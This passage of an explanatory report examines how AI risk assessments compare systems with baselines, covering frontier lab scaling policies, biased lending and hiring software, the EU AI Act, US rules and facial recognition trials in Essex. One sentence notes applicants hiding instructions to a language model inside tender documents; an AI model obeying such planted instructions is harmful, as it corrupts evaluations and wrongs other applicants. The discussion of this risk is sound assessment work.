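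Anthropic has since dropped the clause in the table. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. When a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

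The substitution argument is now more prominent in Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong future safeguards and allowed the company to lower them, whereas the new one starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they still prefer it to the old escape clause, which they say would have given the company a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

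OpenAI's clause may also change. The company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the framework to a new model on 1 September.

### When the baseline moves

If a company compares its model with what is already on the market, its baseline changes with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use, and warns that with a post-AI baseline every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

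Suppose that lending software goes through ten releases, and each one wrongly refuses 2% more people than the one before. If the software that lenders used at the start wrongly refused 1,000 people a year, the tenth release refuses:

1,000 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1,219

Each release passes a test that allows up to 5% more refusals than the release before it. If the same test compares each release with the fixed starting point, the third release fails, with 1,061 refusals, and the tenth has 22% more refusals than the starting point. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic, and it is worse when several companies each add a small increase.

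A moving baseline does not have to cause this drift. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the baseline can move only towards safety. Drift occurs when a policy allows a small increase in danger each time without counting the previous increases.

Percentages can also hide the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the example, a 2% rise means 20 more wrongful refusals at the first release, but it would mean 2,000 if the software had started with 100,000.

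There is also a good argument for the post-AI baseline. The tenth release adds only 24 refusals to those under the ninth, and blocking it would leave the other 195 in place. A regulator needs the smaller figure to decide about that one release and the larger one to decide whether the whole series has gone too far. The same document can use both kinds of baseline. Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological weapons depends on what a team could do compared with, for example, a world that had only the best AI models of 2023, but its analysis of marginal risk takes other developers' current models into account.

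Companies are hard to compare because they measure marginal risk against different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several in use, including human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. Two companies could therefore report the same marginal risk for their models even if one is much more dangerous than the other.

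### If the harm would have come by another route

The claim about the costlier lender is different because people who make it accept that the software caused this particular harm but argue that the person would otherwise have suffered one at least as bad. On a one-year loan of $10,000, repaid at the end, the nurse pays $1,800 in interest instead of the $1,000 her record justifies. At the high-cost lender, she would have paid $4,000. The software leaves her $2,200 better off than that lender would have, although it also overcharges her by $800.

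Whether this defence works depends on what each borrower would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 people take the 18% loan. Without it, 30 would have borrowed at 40%, 50 would have borrowed from a credit union at 11%, and 20 would not have borrowed. The first 30 save $66,000 in total, and the 50 who would have used the credit union pay $35,000 more. The lender can truthfully say that its customers save money overall, but half of them are worse off because of its offer.

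Researchers could estimate these shares by following people through credit records after a lender enters or leaves a market, or by tracking applicants who just missed the lender's cut-off. If the score decided their cases, these applicants show where similar borrowers would have gone without the loan.

The pandemic loans suggest that rejected borrowers often lack alternatives. In the Lendio data, other lenders did not make up for conventional lenders' refusals of Black-owned firms, so "they could have gone elsewhere" would have been a poor defence.

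Hiring software that changes who fills a fixed number of vacancies shifts the harm from some applicants to others. But the argument that the harm would have happened anyway doesn't hold for a woman the employer would have hired without the software.

### Responsibility when others would have done the same

Even when a substitution argument is factually right, it may not excuse anyone. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the illness. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, because excusing one on that ground would mean excusing all five. The simple comparison with a baseline fails here in the same way as in the stolen golf clubs example.

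Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, but they think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to one injury. A company that recognises a risk and then weakens its safeguards because a competitor has none may be in a particularly bad position, since it can't say that the harm was unforeseeable.

The excuse is even weaker for lenders than for asbestos, because an applicant usually needs only one loan and goes without only if every lender refuses her. If four other lenders would approve her, a fifth lender's mistaken refusal does her little harm, but if they would also refuse her, it leaves her with no loan. The mistaken refusal therefore probably did more harm if the other lenders would have refused her too.

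An employer whose own recruiters would have rejected the same applicant has a better case for saying that the software changed nothing. But using software does not make the rejection fair, and the employer is responsible for both ways of deciding. The applicant may also have lost a chance to change the decision, for example by explaining a gap in a resume to a recruiter, even if the recruiter might still have said no. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* raises the questions of who is responsible for an algorithm's predictions and how a person can get it to consider information its designers left out.

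Defenders of substitution arguments can answer that a regulator with a limited budget needs to know what a ban would achieve, as well as who is to blame. Banning one of ten equally biased screening tools may help nobody if employers switch to the other nine. That is a good reason to regulate all ten together rather than leaving the first one alone. The relevant comparison is then with a market in which no vendor sells a biased tool, so it no longer matters how readily employers would switch between vendors.

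## How risk assessments use these comparisons

Before using an AI system, an organisation often writes a risk assessment, in which it lists the harms the system might cause and judges whether they are small enough to go ahead. An assessor can ask whether the harm is acceptable in itself, which is an absolute test, or whether it is greater than under the baseline, which is a relative test. Estimates of marginal contribution let the assessor answer only the relative question.

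Suppose lending software wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants. If the regulator allows 50 and loan officers would have wrongly refused 20, the software passes the absolute test and fails the relative one. If the regulator allows 30 and the officers would have wrongly refused 80, the results are reversed. A lender that dropped the software for breaking the limit would return to loan officers, who wrongly refuse twice as many creditworthy applicants.

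US aviation rules set an absolute limit, requiring that failures severe enough to prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, however often older aircraft failed. British police guidance suggests a limit of this kind for false alerts from facial recognition, but people can also judge a tool in absolute terms without a number. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* describes small-group discussions in which 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics rated 13 uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All four groups that rated software for predicting whether a person will reoffend called it unacceptable, and they objected more to the idea itself than to how well the software worked. That objection would stand even if the software were less biased than police officers.

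### Comparing two systems without knowing the right answers

Relative tests are difficult when nobody knows which decisions were right. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Australia's national science agency, proposes a method for this situation. It defines marginal risk as the new system's risk minus the baseline's. Risk is assessed on separate measures, including performance, fairness, security, privacy and cost, so a new system can be better on some and worse on others.

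Evaluators usually check a system against ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each case. Chen and colleagues give four reasons why it may be missing. The outcome may be impossible to observe, as with selective labels. A government may discover only years later that a supplier it chose committed fraud. Paying three experts to spend five hours on every document would cost too much. And some organisations could measure how accurate or fair their human reviewers are but don't want to.

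MARIA therefore compares how the two systems behave, in three ways:

- Predictability is how steady a system's answers are. Evaluators run the same case several times, reword it or change the order of the information, and see whether the answer changes. They treat the steadier system as less risky.
- Capability covers scores on standard tests, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost. Chen and colleagues also assume that a more capable system can do more harm if nobody controls it, so a higher score does not show which system is safer.
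- Interaction dominance is how well each system does against the other in games that a computer can score. In a persuasion duel, for example, each tries to change what the other believes.

A persuasion duel might show that applicants can easily sway an AI interviewer, but it would probably reveal little about a credit-scoring formula, which doesn't hold conversations.

Evaluators can use one, two or all three kinds of comparison. They declare one system better only if it is at least as good on every measure they chose and better on at least one. Otherwise they call the two systems incomparable and say what further test might settle the question. This rule prevents a gain in speed from offsetting a loss in fairness, but it probably leaves many real comparisons inconclusive.

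### What is lost when nobody measured the old system

Steady behaviour is weak evidence that decisions are right. So is agreement with human reviewers, since software can agree with them by copying their mistakes, as described earlier. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing process has a tolerable risk, although they acknowledge that such processes are often biased and that organisations rarely measure how biased they are.

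Suppose recruiters and software each accept or reject the same 100 applicants, and they disagree about 10 of them. If each applicant has one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, and in the other 90 cases both are right or both are wrong. The software may therefore make anywhere from 10 fewer mistakes than the recruiters to 10 more, and testing how consistent their decisions are cannot narrow that range.

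The evaluators need the right answers only for the 10 cases where the software and the recruiters disagree. If the software was right in seven of them, it made three mistakes there and the recruiters made seven, so the software made four fewer mistakes overall. This supports Chen and colleagues' advice to save expensive checks for high-risk cases where people and the AI disagree. Checking the disagreements would also identify each person newly harmed. It would not show whether either system is acceptable, because both could be wrong about the other 90 cases.

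Chen and colleagues tried part of the method on a task like the tender evaluation described earlier. Originally, two people scored each application, and a third stepped in if their scores were too far apart. In the new process, a language model replaced one of the two. The model and the people were each consistent, but they scored at different levels, and a person and the model agreed less often than two people did. The results also hinted at an advantage for large vendors. The model saved time but created new risks, such as applicants hiding instructions to it in their documents. Chen and colleagues give no figures for these findings, so the size of the differences is unclear. They also assumed from the start that the AI would add no new kind of risk that overwhelmed existing safeguards, which a risk assessment should test.

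### Estimating each step with and without AI

When a harm requires a chain of events, an assessor can estimate the baseline for each step instead of comparing whole systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed this approach at the research organisation SaferAI and tested it on cyberattacks. They calculate:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

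Risk assessments first estimate each quantity for attackers who use little or no AI, mostly from historical records, and then estimate it again for attackers with a particular AI model. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the victim's network | 20% | 30% |
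| Chance of then locking the victim's files | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $1.0 million | $2.7 million |

The marginal contribution is $1.7 million a year. The breakdown also shows where it comes from, so a company could focus on making networks harder to enter.

There are few records of attacks with AI, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the figures for them. The experts consider the hardest task an AI model can reliably complete on a standard test and estimate how much such a model would help at each step of an attack. They give a best guess with a lowest and highest plausible value, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then draws thousands of values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. A single risk model can take the experts up to a month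 of part-time work.

Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice errors in the baseline by falsifying three of 12 estimates before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test involved only one expert. Using numbers also makes the method easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures barely move, the model probably contains a mistake.

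Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the labour market. Discrimination in hiring may be easier to model because it happens in steps, such as the recorded interview and the AI scoring in the experiment by Avery and colleagues. Employers' records could replace much of the guesswork in modelling those steps. Mortgage lenders have few records to compare against, since almost every file goes through underwriting software.

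### What NIST and the EU ask for

In its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that organisations need some human baseline for comparison when AI is meant to assist or replace human activity, such as making decisions. NIST adds that such a baseline is hard to establish systematically because AI performs tasks differently from people. It also advises organisations to consider workable alternatives that do not use AI. The framework is voluntary, and it does not specify how to measure the baseline or how much worse than the baseline a system may be.

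The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is binding, treats as high-risk most systems that employers use to filter or evaluate applicants, lenders use to judge people's creditworthiness, and police use for tasks such as assessing a person's risk of offending. It bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The ban does not generally cover software that ranks places, as PredPol did. The Act also limits police use of live facial recognition in public to certain purposes. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, critics say the exceptions for law enforcement are broad enough to allow much of what the Act appears to restrict.

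Developers of high-risk systems must reduce the risks until those that remain are acceptable, which is an absolute test. Some of the organisations that use these systems must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and lenders that assess creditworthiness, but not to most private employers. The assessment must describe:

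- how the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will do so;
- who is likely to be affected;
- which harms they may suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur.

Nothing on this list requires a comparison with the process the system replaces, so a police force could complete every item without knowing whom its officers stopped before it adopted the system.

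The bans have applied since February 2025. The Act's rules on hiring, credit and policing systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027. Organisations can rely on the later date only if the postponement became law.

### Rules for hiring and lending in the United States

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. The city sets no pass mark and does not require a comparison with how recruiters would have treated the same applicants. Auditors can often combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and they do not have to report each position separately.

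Combining positions can hide disparities. In the pymetrics records, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the four-fifths line, yet 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues also found that 30.7% of Black applicants had applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. Those applicants could not have learned this from an audit that published only the combined ratio.

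Courts may also compare an employer's practice with alternatives under federal employment law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group, even if the employer did not intend it. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

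The alternative can be a method the employer has never used. Suppose that recruiters used to select 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, and that screening software selects 50% and 35%. If another version of the software would select 50% and 42% and predict job performance equally well, the current version selects 7 fewer of every 100 Black applicants than the other version would. An employer that knew about the better version and refused to use it could lose in court, even though its current software produces a smaller disparity than its recruiters did. The recruiters' method could also be the alternative if it had been fairer than the software and just as good at choosing staff.

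Applicants rarely have access to the software, so they cannot easily show that a better version exists. Vendors can train and test many versions, but they have less reason to look for a better one if nobody is likely to sue.

Federal pressure to look for alternatives has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to reduce their enforcement of disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed that the main federal law against credit discrimination should no longer cover disparate impact. But Congress wrote the employment rule into statute in 1991, so an executive order cannot repeal it and applicants can still sue.

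One such group of applicants is suing Workday, whose screening software nearly all Fortune 500 companies use, according to Gao and colleagues. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true. Workday probably could not defeat a disparate-impact claim just by showing that recruiters used to do worse, because courts compare groups of applicants and consider available alternatives. Measuring what the software added would still require knowing how each employer screened applicants before.

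Agarwal and colleagues report that Freddie Mac, in December 2025, and Fannie Mae, in April 2026, began requiring mortgage lenders to document and oversee the AI they use. This documentation would help measure what the AI adds only if lenders also kept some decisions that underwriters had made without it. Agarwal and colleagues also mention a useful baseline from human lending, confidential records from 2018 to 2021 in which lenders cited the vague reason "Other" more often when they refused applicants of color than when they refused comparable White applicants. A language model that does the same may be reproducing a pattern that existed before it.

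### Two studies of facial recognition in Essex

Police in Essex, in the east of England, began using live facial recognition in August 2024. Cameras scan the faces of people in the street, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the software alerts an operator, who checks the match before officers approach the person.

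Essex Police commissioned tests from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, and paused its deployments of live facial recognition after receiving the Cambridge results. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit.

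The two studies' findings are closer than news reports of the pause might suggest. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), both found that the software identified Black men on the watchlist more successfully than any other group, but only the Cambridge researchers found the difference statistically significant.

The Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras during real deployments in Chelmsford (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The software identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. It wrongly identified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If race made no difference, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. Six people are too few to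 settle the matter, but the result is some evidence against the force's statement that neither study found disproportionate false identifications.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the same software on videos recorded in London and Cardiff in 2022, not on people walking past the Essex cameras. The videos showed 401 actors and police cadets walking through crowds. The software identified 89% of them on average, including 94% of Black men and 86% of White men. Based on a statistical test across six groups of men and women, differences this large could easily be due to chance.

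That test checks whether the six groups differ at all, so it can miss a gap between two of them. The laboratory's figures for Black men and White men alone imply a gap of about 3 to 13 percentage points. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the two groups were chosen as the highest and lowest after the results were known. Part of the gap may also come from the filming, since more Black participants attended on the day when the software worked best. Still, the laboratory's results are compatible with the Cambridge finding.

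The studies matter most for choosing the threshold. Lowering it helps the software find more people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts. The table shows the laboratory's results with a watchlist of 180,000 images, about a hundred times as long as those Essex uses. A shorter list should produce fewer false alerts, roughly in proportion to its length.

| Threshold | Black men identified | White men identified | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, White women |
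|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.02% | 0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.33% | 0% |

The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55, which would narrow the gap in correct identifications. By the laboratory's figures, this would also add false alerts, mostly for Black women, so part of the disparity would move from people on the watchlist to people who are not on it. The counts are small, as the 21 false alerts at a threshold of 50 involved only ten people. The force kept its threshold at 55 after the police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised that the gain from lowering it to 51 was not necessarily worth the extra false alerts.

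The laboratory judged fairness partly by an absolute test. National police guidance suggests that false alerts should occur for fewer than 1 in 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000 images, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the laboratory calls the system inequitable. With 1,800 images, the rate is about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory calls it equitable. In both cases, Black women are more likely than White women to trigger a false alert by the same factor, but the shorter list affects very few people.

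### The comparison that Essex lacks

Neither accuracy test compared the system with policing without it. On its website, Essex Police describes a baseline in which an officer stands on a busy high street and tries to spot 1,000 people from photographs. But the force gives no figures for how many people such an officer would find or wrongly stop. Without the system, the force might also have looked for the same people at home.

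Suppose that 100 Black men and 100 White men on the watchlist walk past. By the laboratory's figures, the software would find 94 of the Black men and 86 of the White men. If officers without it would have found 10 and 5, the software widens the gap from 5 men to 8, but Black men go from twice as likely to be found to only 9% more likely. If the officers would have found 5 of each, the software creates a disparity.

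According to Biometric Update, the Cambridge research also examined whether deploying the cameras affected crime levels, which requires a comparison with policing without them. But a finding about crime levels would not show whether the cameras changed the number of wrongful stops or whom officers arrested.

The force's own records give outcomes only with the system in use. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises deployments, reports 120 arrests, 350 correct alerts and four false ones in 76 deployments that scanned almost 2.6 million faces. The website gives the same four false alerts but only 108,000 faces, which would make the false alert rate 24 times as high. The larger figure is more plausible, because 16 deployments listed on the website averaged about 17,600 faces each. Even if the assessment's numbers are right, they do not show how many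 of the 120 people the police would have arrested without the system.

Biometric Update reports a more basic criticism of an earlier assessment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said the force had justified its threshold with test results for another company's software. Even a valid result for one system is weak evidence of another's marginal contribution.

The independent ethics committee that advises the force knew in November 2025 that the two studies had reached different conclusions. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), it advised the force to consider both and to bring the two research teams together to explain the difference. The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the results since then, based on a company announcement.

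### What an assessment has to state

Other people can check a claim about what an AI system adds to a harm only if the assessment states:

- the baseline, and how the organisation measured its results. An imagined officer with a stack of photographs is not enough.
- the population, meaning everyone the system could affect, including people who drop out before anyone decides about them. The assessment should give results for each group and, in hiring, for each job.
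- the stage at which it counts the harm. One deployment listed on the Essex website had no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention, which a count of the software's mistakes would miss.
- the period over which it measured both the system and the baseline, and whether the baseline stays fixed or changes with each new release.
- who is newly harmed, and how many people that is. If the organisation has both decisions for the same cases and knows which were right, it can count them. Otherwise it should give a range.
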